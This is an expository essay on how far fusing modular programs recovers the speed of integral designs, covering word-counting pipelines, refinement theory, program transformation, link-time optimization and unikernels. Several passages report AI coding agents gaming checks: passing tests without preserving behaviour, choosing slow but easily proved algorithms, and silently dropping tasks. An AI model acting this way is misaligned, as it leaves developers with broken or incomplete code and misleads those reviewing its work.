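# How much of the performance of integral design can be recovered by fusing a modular one

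## Modular design, integral design and the gap between them

Engineers can build a complex system from separate parts with defined interfaces, which is modular design, or design all the parts together for the system's task, which is integral design. Modular systems are easier to understand, check and change. Integral systems often run faster or use less material, because one part can do several jobs and designers can remove work that only carries data between parts. Compilers and related tools narrow the gap in speed by fusing separate parts after people have written them. How much of the gap fusing can close is an old question in computer science, and it has become more important in practice since AI systems began to write software faster than people can read it.

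### One task, two programs

*A Literate Program* (Bentley, Knuth and McIlroy, 1986) presents two solutions to the problem of printing the k most common words in a text file and how often each occurs, for a given k. McIlroy's solution is a chain of six steps, each a standard Unix tool that passes lines of text to the next. The first step puts each word on its own line, and the second changes capitals to lower case. The third sorts the lines so that identical words are next to each other, and the fourth replaces each run of identical lines with one copy and a count. The fifth sorts by count, and the last stops after printing k lines.

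Each tool in the chain is a **module**, a part of a system that other parts use only through a stated interface. A module's **interface** is everything it guarantees to its users, which can include order, layout and timing. An interface that guarantees more than its users need is over-specified. For example, the sorting tool guarantees alphabetical order, but the counting step only needs identical lines to be adjacent. A system's **decomposition** is the choice of which parts it has and what each part does.

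Donald Knuth's solution is a single Pascal program built around a hash trie, a tree of letters packed into four arrays so that the program reaches the next letter of a word with one addition. The program uses the trie to recognize repeated words, store their counts and keep the words in alphabetical order. Once it has read the whole file, it turns the links between neighbouring letters into lists of words with equal counts, so it doesn't need a general-purpose sorting routine. This is an **integral design** because Knuth chose and shaped the parts together, and functions and parts do not match one to one.

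Hoyt (2021), in *Performance comparison*, timed programs for a nearly identical task on a 43-megabyte file containing ten copies of the King James Bible. A pipeline like McIlroy's took 14.81 seconds. A hand-optimized C program with its own hash table took 0.23 seconds, making it about 64 times faster.

Some of that difference arises at the boundaries between tools, because each tool writes out text that the next has to read in again. **Fusion**, which merges separately written modules into one implementation with the same overall behavior, can remove this extra work. But the pipeline also sorts every occurrence of every word, while the C program counts words in a table as it reads them. McIlroy observed that all the pipeline's time went into sorting. He expected a speedup of about ten times from counting in a table first, while keeping the standard tools for case conversion and the final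 sort. A large part of the gap in this example therefore comes from the choice of algorithm, and a programmer could close much of it without giving up modules.

### Why reviewers prefer modules

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic account of how to choose modules. Its example is a program that takes a set of lines, forms every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. Most programmers would follow the flowchart and make one module for each step (input, shifting, alphabetizing and output). These modules all work on the same tables in memory. Parnas proposed instead listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and having each module hide one of them from the others. If the programmers later stop packing four characters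 into each memory word, they have to change every module in the flowchart version, but only the module that stores lines in Parnas's version.

For a reviewer, the main benefit is being able to study the system one module at a time, which Parnas called comprehensibility. To understand the output module of the flowchart version, a reader must also know something about the input, shifting and alphabetizing modules. Parnas called this a subjective judgement, and his example was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, so his paper illustrates the criterion more than it tests it.

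The word-counting programs show the same effect. A user of the pipeline can count words that contain digits by editing one argument of the first tool. In Knuth's program, the size of the alphabet appears as 26, 27 and 52 in different places, and McIlroy doubted that anyone could change it with confidence. Errors are also harder to notice in merged code. Hoyt's optimized Go program reads, splits and lower-cases text in a single loop, and its first published version sometimes cut a word in two at the end of a partial read and counted both halves.

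*The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) draws the corresponding distinction for manufactured products. In a modular architecture, each function belongs to one component, and engineers can change one component without having to change its neighbours. In an integral architecture, a function is spread over several components, a component serves several functions, or a change to one component forces a change to another. A modular trailer has a box to protect the cargo, a bed to carry it and springs to suspend it. In Ulrich's integral trailer, slots cut into the body leave strips of material that act as the springs. Engineers can test the components of a modular product independently, but they have to assemble the subsystems of an integral product before testing them.

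Ulrich also gave a reason why integral designs persist. Some kinds of performance, such as the brightness of a tail lamp, depend on one region of a product, and a modular architecture serves these well. Others, such as mass, depend on nearly every component, and Ulrich argued that only an integral architecture can optimize them. Some high-performance motorcycles, for example, have no separate frame because the engine and transmission casing carries the load. The argument is conceptual, and Ulrich did not measure the size of the advantage. A program's running time can be either kind of performance, depending on whether most of it is spent in one inner loop or comes from data layouts that all the parts share.

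AI-written code makes the reviewer's side of this trade-off more important. A developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) cites a systematic review in which review times rose by up to 91% with AI assistance, while overall delivery did not improve. The same case study argues that no reviewer can keep all the dependencies in mind when one change spans hundreds of interdependent files. Modules may also help the AI that writes the code. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of AI-generated banking software, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks once a specification grew past a few pages.

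### Reviewing the modules and shipping the fused program

Parnas knew that hiding decisions inside modules could slow a program down. If every function in an interface became an ordinary subroutine call, the program would switch between modules constantly and in most cases run slower than the flowchart version. He proposed a tool that would let programmers write as if the functions were subroutines, then assemble the code in whatever form was efficient, even if the module boundaries disappeared. This is an early description of fusion. It depends on the fact that a program, unlike a trailer, can have one representation for people to read and another for the machine to run.

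*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) applies the idea to software written by AI agents. People write and review short modular specifications. Agents then write one fused implementation and a formal proof that it satisfies the specifications, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. The fused implementation ships without anyone reading its code.

Hickey's example is a message router with one specification for the message format, one for access permissions, and one for rate limits and running cost. A direct implementation passes over each message three times and builds an intermediate record of the header. The fused version replaces several later length checks with a single one at the start and does not build the intermediate record. In Hickey's illustrative figures, the reviewer reads a 15-line change to the specification and does not read the 350 lines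 of code or the 1,200 lines of proof. Hickey has working tools for checking specifications and a formal model of x86-64 processor instructions, but the language agents would use to fuse modules and the fleet of agents that would do this across teams are still proposals.

The strategy needs fusion to be **semantics-preserving**, meaning it changes no behaviour that the specification makes observable. A **verified transformation** comes with a machine-checked proof of this, either one proof for all inputs or a separate proof for each output. Where a specification leaves choices open, the proof can establish refinement, a weaker relation in which the program shows only behaviours that the specification allows.

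The proving step already works on a modest scale. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to speed up programs in Lean, a language for both running code and proving theorems about it. The agents had to prove that each rewrite returned the same results as the original. They found a faster version and proved it equivalent for 156 of 189 small functions. A typical rewrite changed only one function, so the experiment is better evidence about the feasibility of proof and the effort it takes than about merging modules.

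A proof of correctness does not guarantee everything a developer cares about. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write both code and proofs, some agents replaced an efficient assignment algorithm with one that tries every permutation, which was easy to prove correct but far too slow to use. The specification can also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that agents wrote and verified, reports a defect in a cryptographic encoder that the proof missed because the formal specification did not match the published standard. People still have to catch such errors, which is the reason to keep the specification in modules they can read.

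A developer could also use **unaudited integral generation**, in which an AI system produces an integral design that is tested but neither reviewed by people nor proved equivalent to a reviewed specification. Tests offer limited protection because an agent that optimizes for speed can pass them without preserving behaviour. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels (single programs launched on a graphics processor) that one optimization system had accepted.

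### Measuring what fusion recovers

If fusion brought a modular program all the way to integral speed, developers would have no performance reason to choose the unaudited route. The **recovery share**, R, expresses how far fusion gets. With T for running time,

R = ln(T_modular / T_fused) / ln(T_modular / T_integral)

R is 0 if fusion gains nothing and 1 if the fused program runs as fast as the integral one. It can be negative if fusion slows the program down, and it can exceed 1 if the fused program is faster than the integral one.

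Suppose the modular program takes 100 seconds, the fused program 80 and the integral program 40. Fusion made the program 1.25 times faster, and the integral program is 2.5 times faster than the modular one. R is then ln 1.25 / ln 2.5, or about 24%. Measuring in seconds gives a higher figure, because fusion saves 20 of the 60 seconds that the integral program saves, or 33%.

The logarithm is there because speedups multiply. The full factor of 2.5 combines a factor of 1.25 from fusion with a factor of 2 from better algorithms or data layouts. Fusion accounts for 33% of the seconds saved if it comes first and cuts the time from 100 to 80 seconds, but only 17% if it comes second and cuts the time from 50 to 40. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 24% of the speedup in either order.

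How informative R is depends on the programs used to calculate it, and the choice of baseline can change the gap enormously. Hoyt made the pipeline about eight times faster by setting the sorting tool to compare raw bytes and giving it a larger memory buffer. He also wrote a simple C program before the optimized one.

| Pipeline | Compared with simple C (0.96 s) | Compared with optimized C (0.23 s) |
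|---|---|---|
| Default settings (14.81 s) | 15 times slower | 64 times slower |
| Byte-order sort, larger buffer (1.83 s) | 1.9 times slower | 8 times slower |

Changing the two settings, without any fusion, closes about half of the 64-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. A study that fused the default pipeline and also changed the settings would greatly overstate the effect of fusion.

The same problem appears in the results of Ye and colleagues, who translated 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and then had agents optimize the translations. On average, the optimized versions ran 1.12 times as fast as the translations, but at only 0.148 times the speed of the original programs. If the originals were treated as the integral design, R would be about 6%. That figure would be misleading because the gap arose in the move to Lean and is little evidence about modularity.

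R also depends on how much each program has been tuned. Optimization made Hoyt's C program about four times faster and the C++ program about six times faster, and none of these four versions is a chain of separate tools. If specialists tune the integral program and nobody tunes the modular one, R reflects the difference in tuning as much as the difference in design. The choice of workload can also mislead. Bentley had asked for a program that could handle a twenty-page paper, and McIlroy calculated that Knuth's fixed table would probably overflow on the full Bible and ignore some words that first appear late in the text. A benchmark on short files would measure that design's speed but not reveal this limit. Timing noise can also obscure small gaps. Ye and colleagues cite a test in which pairs of identical programs showed an average apparent speedup of 1.12 times.

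Even with a reliable value of R, we would not know whether developers would accept the fused program. They would look at the remaining slowdown, which equals the original gap raised to the power 1 − R. If fusion recovers 90% of a 64-fold gap, the program still takes about 1.5 times as long as the integral one. If the original gap is only 1.1-fold, the program takes just 10% longer even when fusion recovers nothing. The share that fusion recovers has to be measured, and it may differ greatly between mechanisms. Whether developers would tolerate the remaining slowdown depends on how much they value speed and what they would lose by giving up review.

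In 1986 McIlroy thought that, for a program like Knuth's, the small gain in efficiency from integrating the steps would rarely justify the loss of flexibility. He was weighing that gain against weeks of expert labour, which AI agents now make much cheaper. Developers also may not place much value on review, since *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that some already accept AI-generated code with little or no review.

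## What a transformation that preserves behaviour can and cannot reach

Whether fusion can turn a modular program into a particular integral one depends on which behaviour it has to preserve. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, describe a system as a set of permitted behaviours, each of which is a sequence of states. A state has an external part, which users can see, and an internal part, which they cannot. With Vis(P) for the set of externally visible behaviours of P, and ⊆ for "is contained in", the formal definition of refinement is

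P refines S if and only if Vis(P) ⊆ Vis(S)

This condition does not restrict internal states. It does not restrict the number of steps either, because Abadi and Lamport treat two behaviours as the same if they differ only in how often a state repeats. A program can therefore be much faster than its specification and still refine it, unless the specification makes time visible.

In the word-counting example, if only the input file and the printed list are external, any program that prints the right words and counts refines the specification and so is correct, whatever its parts, data layouts and algorithms. This includes Knuth's program and McIlroy's pipeline if their output is right. Requiring fusion to preserve external behaviour therefore rules out no correct integral design, and fusion can change the decomposition.

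The answer changes if the inner interfaces must also be preserved. If the lines passing from the sorting tool to the counting tool count as external, a program must produce every occurrence of every word in sorted order. Knuth's program, which uses a trie, never produces such a list, so it no longer qualifies. Most integral designs fail this test, since much of their advantage comes from not computing what the inner interfaces carry.

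It also matters whether the fused program has to match the modular program or only its specification. If the specification doesn't fix the order of words with equal counts, an integral program can print them in any order. But a compiler is normally given only the program, so it has to reproduce whatever order the pipeline produces.

### Two derivations by rewriting

Burstall and Darlington (1977) introduced a system of rules for turning a simple, clear program into a more efficient one. A program in their system is a set of recursive equations, and each rule produces a new equation from existing ones. Unfolding replaces a call to a function with the function's body, and folding does the reverse. The other rules define a new function, substitute a particular case for a variable, give a name to a subexpression, or apply a law such as x + y = y + x.

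The standard example is the Fibonacci function:

```
f(0)   = 1
f(1)   = 1
f(n+2) = f(n+1) + f(n)
```

Each call leads to two more, which largely repeat each other's work. Computing f(30) this way takes about 2.7 million calls, and the number grows exponentially with n. The solution is to define a function g that returns two neighbouring values together, a technique called tupling:

```
g(n)   = (f(n+1), f(n))                               define
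g(0)   = (f(1), f(0)) = (1, 1)                        substitute, unfold
g(n+1) = (f(n+2), f(n+1))                             substitute
       = (f(n+1) + f(n), f(n+1))                      unfold f(n+2)
       = (u + v, u)  where (u, v) = (f(n+1), f(n))    name
       = (u + v, u)  where (u, v) = g(n)              fold
```

The last line no longer contains f. Since f(n) is the second component of g(n), the new program computes f(30) with 31 calls to g, and the number of calls grows linearly with n.

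Tupling can also merge two modules. In an example from FOLDOC's *tupling*, an entry in an online dictionary of computing, a program computes a mean as sum(l) / length(l), and each function goes through the whole list. Writing x:xs for a list with first element x and remaining elements xs, the derivation is:

```
t(l)    = (sum(l), length(l))                         define
t([])   = (0, 0)                                      substitute, unfold
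t(x:xs) = (x + sum(xs), 1 + length(xs))               substitute, unfold
        = (x + s, 1 + n)  where (s, n) = t(xs)        name, fold
mean(l) = s / n  where (s, n) = t(l)
```

The new program goes through the list once but does as many additions as before. It therefore saves a fixed share of the work, whereas the gain for Fibonacci grows without limit.

A programmer would probably also want to replace the recursion with a loop that adds from the front of the list. Pettorossi and Proietti, in *Rules and Strategies for Program Transformation*, show how to do this for recursions of this shape if the operation is associative. Integer addition is associative, but floating-point addition is not, because the machine rounds each intermediate sum. With floating-point numbers, the loop may therefore change the last digits of the mean, so it is a legitimate replacement only if those digits are not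 part of the behaviour to preserve.

The first line of each derivation is a definition that someone had to think of, which researchers called a "eureka" step. *Transformational Synthesis* (Bodik, 2006), a set of lecture slides, classifies new definitions and the choice of cases as steps that need invention, applying laws as a step that needs discretion, and the rest as mechanical.

The rules also do not quite guarantee equivalence. Folding the equation f(x) = x + 1 with itself gives f(x) = f(x), which never returns a result. Pettorossi and Proietti explain that a derived program gives the original answer if it terminates, but the developer has to check separately that it does.

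### How far the rewriting rules reach

Zhu (1994), in *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations*, proved a limit on what these rules can achieve. The limit concerns the depth of recursion, roughly the length of the longest chain of calls within calls. If the rules turn program E into program F, there is a constant K, the same for all inputs, such that

depth of F ≥ (depth of E) / K

Linear search through a table of a million entries can need a million nested calls, while binary search needs about 20. This ratio grows with the size of the table, so no constant K is large enough, and the rules cannot turn linear search into binary search or, for the same reason, insertion sort into merge sort. Adding auxiliary functions does not help. Tupling could still make Fibonacci exponentially faster because the original program's depth was only linear, and its waste came from repeating calls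 in separate branches of the recursion.

How the original program is written also affects what the rules can reach. Zhu wrote bubble sort in two ways that a reviewer might consider equally clear. The version written as a pair of nested loops has a depth proportional to n² for a list of n items, so the rules can never turn it into a sort that takes less than n² time. The version written as a function that picks out the smallest item and then sorts the rest has a depth proportional to n, so this limit doesn't apply.

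However, this limit comes from the set of rules and does not apply to every transformation that preserves behaviour. Pettorossi and Proietti derived a Fibonacci program that runs in time logarithmic in n, a speedup that Zhu's theorem rules out for the basic system. They used an identity that expresses the value at n + k in terms of values near n and k. Zhu's system accepts laws about primitive operations such as addition, but this identity is a fact about the recursive function and needs a proof by induction. A system that accepts proved facts of this kind can replace one algorithm with another.

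### Changing how a program stores its data

Integral designs often differ from modular ones in their data layouts as well as their algorithms. Data refinement is the theory of replacing one representation of data with another. *Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) defines a data type as a set of values, operations on them, and steps that create a value at the start and extract a result at the end. A concrete type C refines an abstract type A if every complete program that uses C produces only results that the same program could produce using A.

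Checking every program directly is impossible, so He and colleagues gave a method that checks one operation at a time. The developer chooses a relation M that links each abstract value to the concrete values that can represent it. Writing X;Y for "X followed by Y", M is a downward simulation if

```
C_start      ⊆  A_start ; M
M ; C_i      ⊆  A_i ; M        for every operation i
M ; C_finish ⊆  A_finish
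```

The middle condition means that if a concrete value represents an abstract one, the concrete operation turns it into a value that represents a result the abstract operation allows. If all three conditions hold, C refines A.

*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives an example similar to the one above. A system receives integers one at a time and, after each one, outputs the mean of those received so far. One version stores the whole list of inputs, and the other stores only their count and sum. For a simulation from the first version to the second, M links each list to its length and sum. Appending x to the list corresponds to adding 1 to the count and x to the sum, so the middle condition holds.

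Abadi and Lamport's method instead uses a refinement mapping, a function that calculates the specification's internal state from the program's. This is easy when the program stores the list and the specification uses totals. Fusion would usually need the reverse, with the list in the readable specification and the totals in the fast program. No refinement mapping exists in that case, because the totals do not determine the list. The inputs 3 and −2 give a count of 2 and a sum of 1, and so do the inputs 0 and 1. The solution is to add a history variable, which records past inputs for the proof without affecting what the program does.

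Sometimes the proof needs information about the future. Abadi and Lamport describe a system that displays ten arbitrary values. The specification chooses all ten before displaying any, but the program chooses each value as it displays it. The visible behaviour is the same, but the program's state does not contain the values it has yet to choose. A prophecy variable supplies them by guessing future choices. For such cases, He and colleagues use an upward simulation, which runs from concrete values to abstract ones. A third difficulty arises when the specification takes more steps than the program, as often happens when the program is fused. The proof then has to add idle steps to the program.

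These methods are complete under certain conditions, meaning that a proof of the required form exists whenever the refinement holds. For He and colleagues, every operation must have at least one result for every state, and an upward simulation may link a concrete value to only finitely many abstract ones. One upward and one downward simulation are then always enough. Abadi and Lamport's theorem has three conditions:

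- The program must be machine closed. Any requirement that something eventually happens must not also forbid finite sequences of steps that the program's transition rules allow.
- The specification must have finite invisible nondeterminism. Only finitely many internal histories can fit any finite stretch of visible behaviour.
- The specification must be internally continuous. It must be possible to recognize any forbidden behaviour from its visible part and a finite portion of the whole.

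If these conditions hold and the program implements the specification, adding history and prophecy variables makes a refinement mapping possible. Lamport and Merz describe a later version that needs no such conditions on the specification, only a sufficiently expressive language. But its general proof encodes a complete behaviour in a single constant, which they say defeats the purpose of reasoning about individual states. They report that they never managed to use the original prophecy variables on a realistic example. Completeness guarantees that a suitable proof exists, but someone still has to find it, and it may be unmanageable.

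The method of He and colleagues also requires the concrete type to have the same operations as the abstract one, so applying it to a single module changes the module's data layout but not its interface. To change the decomposition, a developer has to apply the method to the whole system, with the outer interface as the set of operations.

### Undecidability and the absence of a best program

Several general theorems seem to set stricter limits. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. For any program P, we can build a program Q that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q returns 0 for every n if and only if P never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether Q is equivalent to a program that always returns 0 would therefore also decide whether P ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936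 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

This rules out a tool that settles every case, but many cases are easy, including the two derivations above. A fusion tool can discard any candidate it cannot prove correct, but it will sometimes discard a correct design, because any sound proof system leaves some true equivalences unproved. The theorem cannot be used to estimate how often this happens with programs that people want to run. Equivalence is decidable in principle on real computers because their memory is finite, but a program with one kilobyte of memory already has 2^8192 possible memory states.

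No compiler can produce the best program for every input, a related result that compiler writers call the "full employment theorem". Suppose a compiler always produced the shortest equivalent program. Given a program that runs forever without output, it would have to return the shortest infinite loop. The compiler's output would then show whether the original program ever stops, which no algorithm can determine in general. A similar argument applies to speed. For any correct compiler, there is therefore another that does better on at least one program.

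The theorem applies equally to an AI system that writes an integral design from scratch, so it gives no reason to expect a gap between fused and integral programs. The recovery share compares a fused program with an existing integral one, and matching that program does not require finding the best possible one.

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 shows that some tasks have no best program. For any computable function r, however fast it grows, there is a task for which every program has a faster rival. If the first program takes time T₁(n) and the rival T₂(n), then r(T₂(n)) ≤ T₁(n) for all but finitely many inputs. If r(t) is 2^t, the rival's time on those inputs is at most the logarithm of the original's. The finitely many exceptions could include every input anyone will ever use. Blum also constructed these tasks for the proof, and the theorem does not imply that ordinary tasks are like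 them. Sorting by comparison, for example, allows no such speedup, because every method needs roughly n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case and merge sort comes close to that.

The size of the search is a more practical obstacle, though not always a serious one. A chain of 40 steps can be divided into groups of neighbouring steps to fuse in 2^39, or about 550 billion, ways. If the performance of each group does not depend on the others, a standard method called dynamic programming finds the best division after evaluating only the 820 possible groups.

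Searching for new algorithms is harder because there is no list of useful definitions to choose from. Pettorossi and Proietti note that a derivation may have to pass through a slower program to reach a faster one, so a search that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck. They knew of no general theory for choosing steps that guarantee a faster result. Bodik describes an early system that handled this by following a restricted pattern of unfolding and folding, with the user supplying the eureka definitions and the laws. Hu, Iwasaki and Takeichi wrote in *Cheap Tupling Transformation* that even automatic tupling had been kept out of practical compilers by the overhead of tracking function calls and the need to prevent endless unfolding. They proposed simpler rules for a narrower class of programs.

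### Finding a design and certifying it

He and colleagues noted that their definition of refinement, a condition to check once both types are known, does not indicate how to develop the concrete type. Their simulation method helps with part of the development, because a developer who has chosen M can calculate the least restrictive specification that each concrete operation must meet. In the running-mean example, choosing to represent a list by its count and sum determines what appending a number must do, but making that choice is the creative step.

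Certification does not depend on where that choice came from. Zhu had to forbid auxiliary definitions that redefine existing functions, because otherwise a user could add any program, even an incorrect one, to the original equations and select it as the result. A separate proof of refinement would remove this danger, and the new program could then come from a compiler, an engineer or an AI system that had designed it as a single piece. Finding the program may take an extensive search or a new idea, while checking a finished formal proof is mechanical and always terminates. The difficulty of producing the proof lies between the two and depends on the design and the available proof tools.

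## Removing the cost of crossing module boundaries

Compilers and operating systems already fuse modules routinely, though generally without machine-checked proofs. Much of the overhead they remove comes from crossing module boundaries, and it varies greatly with the type of boundary. A call from one source file to another takes a few instructions. A call from an application into the operating system also triggers a series of checks, and a call to a service on another machine requires packing the data into a message and sending it over a network.

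### Link-time optimization

A C compiler normally translates one source file at a time into an object file of machine code, and a linker joins the object files into a program. While it compiles one file, the compiler has no access to the functions in the others. It has to leave calls to them in place, and it has to keep every function that another file might call. In this example, one file decides which characters belong to a word and another file uses it:

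```
/* letters.c */
int in_word(int c, int digits) {
    if (digits && c >= '0' && c <= '9') return 1;
    return c >= 'a' && c <= 'z';
}

/* count.c */
if (in_word(c, 0)) length++;
```

**Link-time optimization (LTO)** postpones part of the compiler's work until all the files are available. Arm's *An LTO Primer*, a tutorial from the chip designer, and Glek and Hubička (2010), in *Optimizing real-world applications with GCC Link Time Optimization*, describe how the GCC compiler does this:

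1. When GCC compiles each file, it stores an intermediate version of the code in the object file. This version still contains the functions, types and variables that machine code obscures.
2. At link time, GCC reads the intermediate code from all the files and builds a call graph, in which each node is a function and each edge is a call.
3. Constant propagation uses the graph to find arguments that never vary. If every call to `in_word` passes 0 for `digits`, GCC can put 0 into the function and delete the line that tests for digits.
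4. Inlining replaces the call with what remains of the function, so the second file now contains `if (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') length++;`.
5. Dead-code removal deletes `in_word`, because nothing calls it any more.

The third and fifth steps are safe only if no code outside the program can call `in_word`. Glek and Hubička wrote that LTO brings relatively minor benefits unless the compiler can assume that it has the whole program. On Linux, another library may by default replace any visible function in a shared library when the program runs, so the compiler can't inline such a function even when it has the code. Developers can give up this ability to replace functions with a compiler option. Jambor, Hubička and colleagues write in *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15* that doing so makes some projects, including the Python interpreter, significantly faster.

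Merging a whole program takes a lot of memory and time. *ThinLTO* (Johnson, Amini and Li, 2017) describes a method for the LLVM compiler that needs less of both. During compilation, LLVM adds a short summary to each file that lists each function's size and the functions and variables it refers to. The link step combines these summaries without loading any code and chooses which functions each file should import from the others. LLVM then optimizes all the files in parallel, each with its own copies of the functions it imports.

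LLVM chooses which functions to import mainly by size. By default, it imports functions of fewer than 100 instructions, and the limit shrinks by 30% with each further step along a chain of calls. On a Google advertising program with almost two million functions and variables, full LTO in LLVM had not finished after two hours, while ThinLTO took about seven and a half minutes. Code built with ThinLTO was often as fast as code built with full LTO, and LLVM's own C compiler ran 5–8% faster than without LTO. When Johnson and colleagues switched off the importing of code from other files, most of the gain disappeared in nearly every benchmark.

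Arm's *Potential Gains* compares the performance of SPECint2017, a standard set of processor-intensive programs, when compiled using GCC 15.1 with and without LTO. LTO improved performance by a geometric mean of about 3.4%. The largest gains listed are 11% for `mcf`, 9.9% for `deepsjeng` and 6.6% for `leela`, and Arm attributes gains like these to frequent calls between files. Some programs became up to 10% smaller, and others grew by 15% or more because inlining copies code.

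These results don't give a recovery share, since there were no integral versions of the programs to compare with. If an integral version were twice as fast, a gain of 3.4% would correspond to an R of about 5%. If calls between files had slowed the program by only 3.4% and the integral version had no other advantage, R would be 100%. A small gain from LTO is therefore compatible with either a large remaining gap or none.

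### Separating fusion from profile data

Published results often combine LTO with profile-guided optimization, in which the compiler uses a record of which parts of a program run most often to decide what to inline and where to place code in memory. An integral program can benefit from a profile too, so the gain from profile data is a poor measure of how much modularity slows a program.

Xu and Shen reported the effects of profile data and ThinLTO separately in *Optimizing the Linux kernel with AutoFDO including ThinLTO and Propeller*. In a test that exchanged small network messages, profile data reduced latency by 10.6% or 11.8%, depending on how they collected the profile. Adding ThinLTO reduced it by a further 1.8% or 1.3%. For a service at Meta that spent 30% of its processor time in the kernel (the core of the operating system), profile data saved about 5–6% of processor use and ThinLTO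 about 1%. Xu and Shen did not report ThinLTO without profile data, so its effect alone could be different.

Two other tools, Google's Propeller and Facebook's BOLT, use profiles after the main compilation. Propeller relinks a program so that frequently run blocks of code are close together, and BOLT rearranges the finished executable. In Xu and Shen's network test, ThinLTO and Propeller together reduced latency by 3.3–4.5% beyond profile data alone. Tallam (2019), in *[RFC] Propeller*, reported that BOLT improved large Google programs by 2–6% after ThinLTO and profile-guided optimization. In *AI-PROPELLER*, the successor project to *Propeller*, an AI system evolved new rules for placing code and gained 0.23–1.6%. These tools mainly change where code sits in memory, which they could also do for an integral program.

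The effects of fusion and profile data are harder to separate when a program chooses at run time which function to call, as C++ programs often do. A profile can show that one function is the usual choice. The compiler then adds a test for that function, inlines a copy to run when the test succeeds, and keeps the ordinary call for other cases. In Johnson and colleagues' tests with ThinLTO, this made one benchmark almost 6% faster and another about 5% faster.

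Profile-guided optimization keeps a program correct for every input, but the speedup depends on the profile being representative. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025), it made a synthetic program more than 2.2 times faster when execution followed the same path as in the profiling run. When execution took different paths, the optimized program could be slower than the same program compiled without a profile.

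### Linking an application into the operating system

An operating-system kernel manages memory, devices and network connections for all the applications on a machine. Applications run with fewer privileges and request these services through system calls. For each call, the processor switches to a more privileged mode, and the kernel runs entry and exit code that switches stacks and checks for waiting signals and for other tasks that should run. A **unikernel** is a single program that contains one application and the operating-system code it needs, so it can replace system calls with ordinary function calls.

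Raza, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Unikernel Linux (UKL)*, added this as an option to Linux with 1,250 lines of changes. They tested it with Redis, a widely used database that keeps its data in memory. On a physical server, they compared three versions with ordinary Linux:

| Version | Gain in throughput | Latency of the slowest 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | – | 3.26 ms |
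| Redis in the kernel | 1.6% | 3.25 ms |
| Also without entry and exit checks | 12% | 2.91 ms |
| Also with a direct route to TCP | 26% | 2.54 ms |

Linking alone achieved little because the processor's system-call instruction is already fast and the kernel still ran its checks. The second version skipped many of those checks and used a faster instruction to return from interrupts. The third removed layers inside the kernel. Redis's reads and writes normally pass through code that also handles files and other types of connection before they reach the code for TCP, the network protocol Redis uses. Raza and colleagues changed ten lines of Redis to call the TCP code directly.

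This last version executed 13% fewer instructions than ordinary Linux but used 22% fewer processor cycles. Raza and colleagues think the remaining code ran faster because it fetched less data from the slower cache that the processor cores share. Counting the instructions at a boundary can therefore underestimate how much the boundary slows the system.

### How much of the gap to Unikraft did linking close?

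Raza and colleagues also compared their system with Unikraft, a unikernel written from scratch and introduced by Kuenzer, Bădoiu and colleagues in *Unikraft* (2021). The test ran Redis in a virtual machine with one processor core and also included Linux 4.0 and Lupine, a version of Linux 4.0 that runs the application in the processor's privileged mode.

| System | Reads (millions per second) | Writes (millions per second) |
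|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| UKL, linking alone | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| UKL, checks bypassed | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| UKL, direct route to TCP | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Linux 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Lupine | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Unikraft | 1.08 | 0.91 |

If Unikraft stands in for the integral design, the recovery share for reads is

R = ln(0.77 / 0.72) / ln(1.08 / 0.72) ≈ 17%

R is about 13% for writes. The published figures have only two decimal places, so rounding alone could put R for reads anywhere from about 13% to 20%. Without the direct route to TCP, R is zero or slightly negative.

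This number is hard to interpret because the systems differ in several ways. Linux 4.0, an older kernel without any fusion, outperformed every version of UKL. Raza and colleagues attribute its lead over Linux 5.14 to differences in kernel version, build settings and the C library. Those differences would close about 26% of the gap to Unikraft, more than the linking and shortcuts did.

The single core also put Linux at a disadvantage, because its background tasks competed with Redis for processor time. When Raza and colleagues gave the virtual machine a second core, Linux reached 0.94 million reads per second and UKL with the direct route reached 1.00 million. Measured against Unikraft, which supported only one core, R would then be about 45%, although the direct route still made Redis only about 6% faster.

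Security settings also affect the size of the gap. Raza and colleagues turned off Linux's protections against Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit flaws in processors. Kuenzer and colleagues had measured Unikraft at 1.7 to 2.7 times the performance of Linux in a virtual machine, and Raza and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage they found to turning the protections off. *A Linux in Unikernel Clothing* (Kuo, Williams and colleagues, 2020) found in a test on Linux 5.0 that one of these protections can make system calls ten times slower. Security protections can therefore account for much of a modular system's overhead at this boundary.

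The experiment also left out link-time optimization (LTO), a large part of fusion. At the time, developers could build the Linux kernel with LTO only by using the Clang compiler, but the standard C library that UKL used needed GCC. The compiler therefore couldn't inline functions or propagate constants between Redis and the kernel, so full fusion might recover more than 17%.

Some of UKL's gains, however, came from changes that don't preserve behaviour in general. The direct route works only because the programmer knows that Redis always uses TCP for these calls, and no tool checked this. Partial evaluation, which specializes code to facts known in advance, could produce a similar shortcut automatically. Skipping the entry and exit checks is also unsafe for some applications. Because Redis runs with the kernel's privileges, Linux no longer protects other programs on the machine from it. A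 system-call interface such as POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, normally comes with that protection, so UKL is a legitimate replacement only where something else provides it, such as a separate virtual machine.

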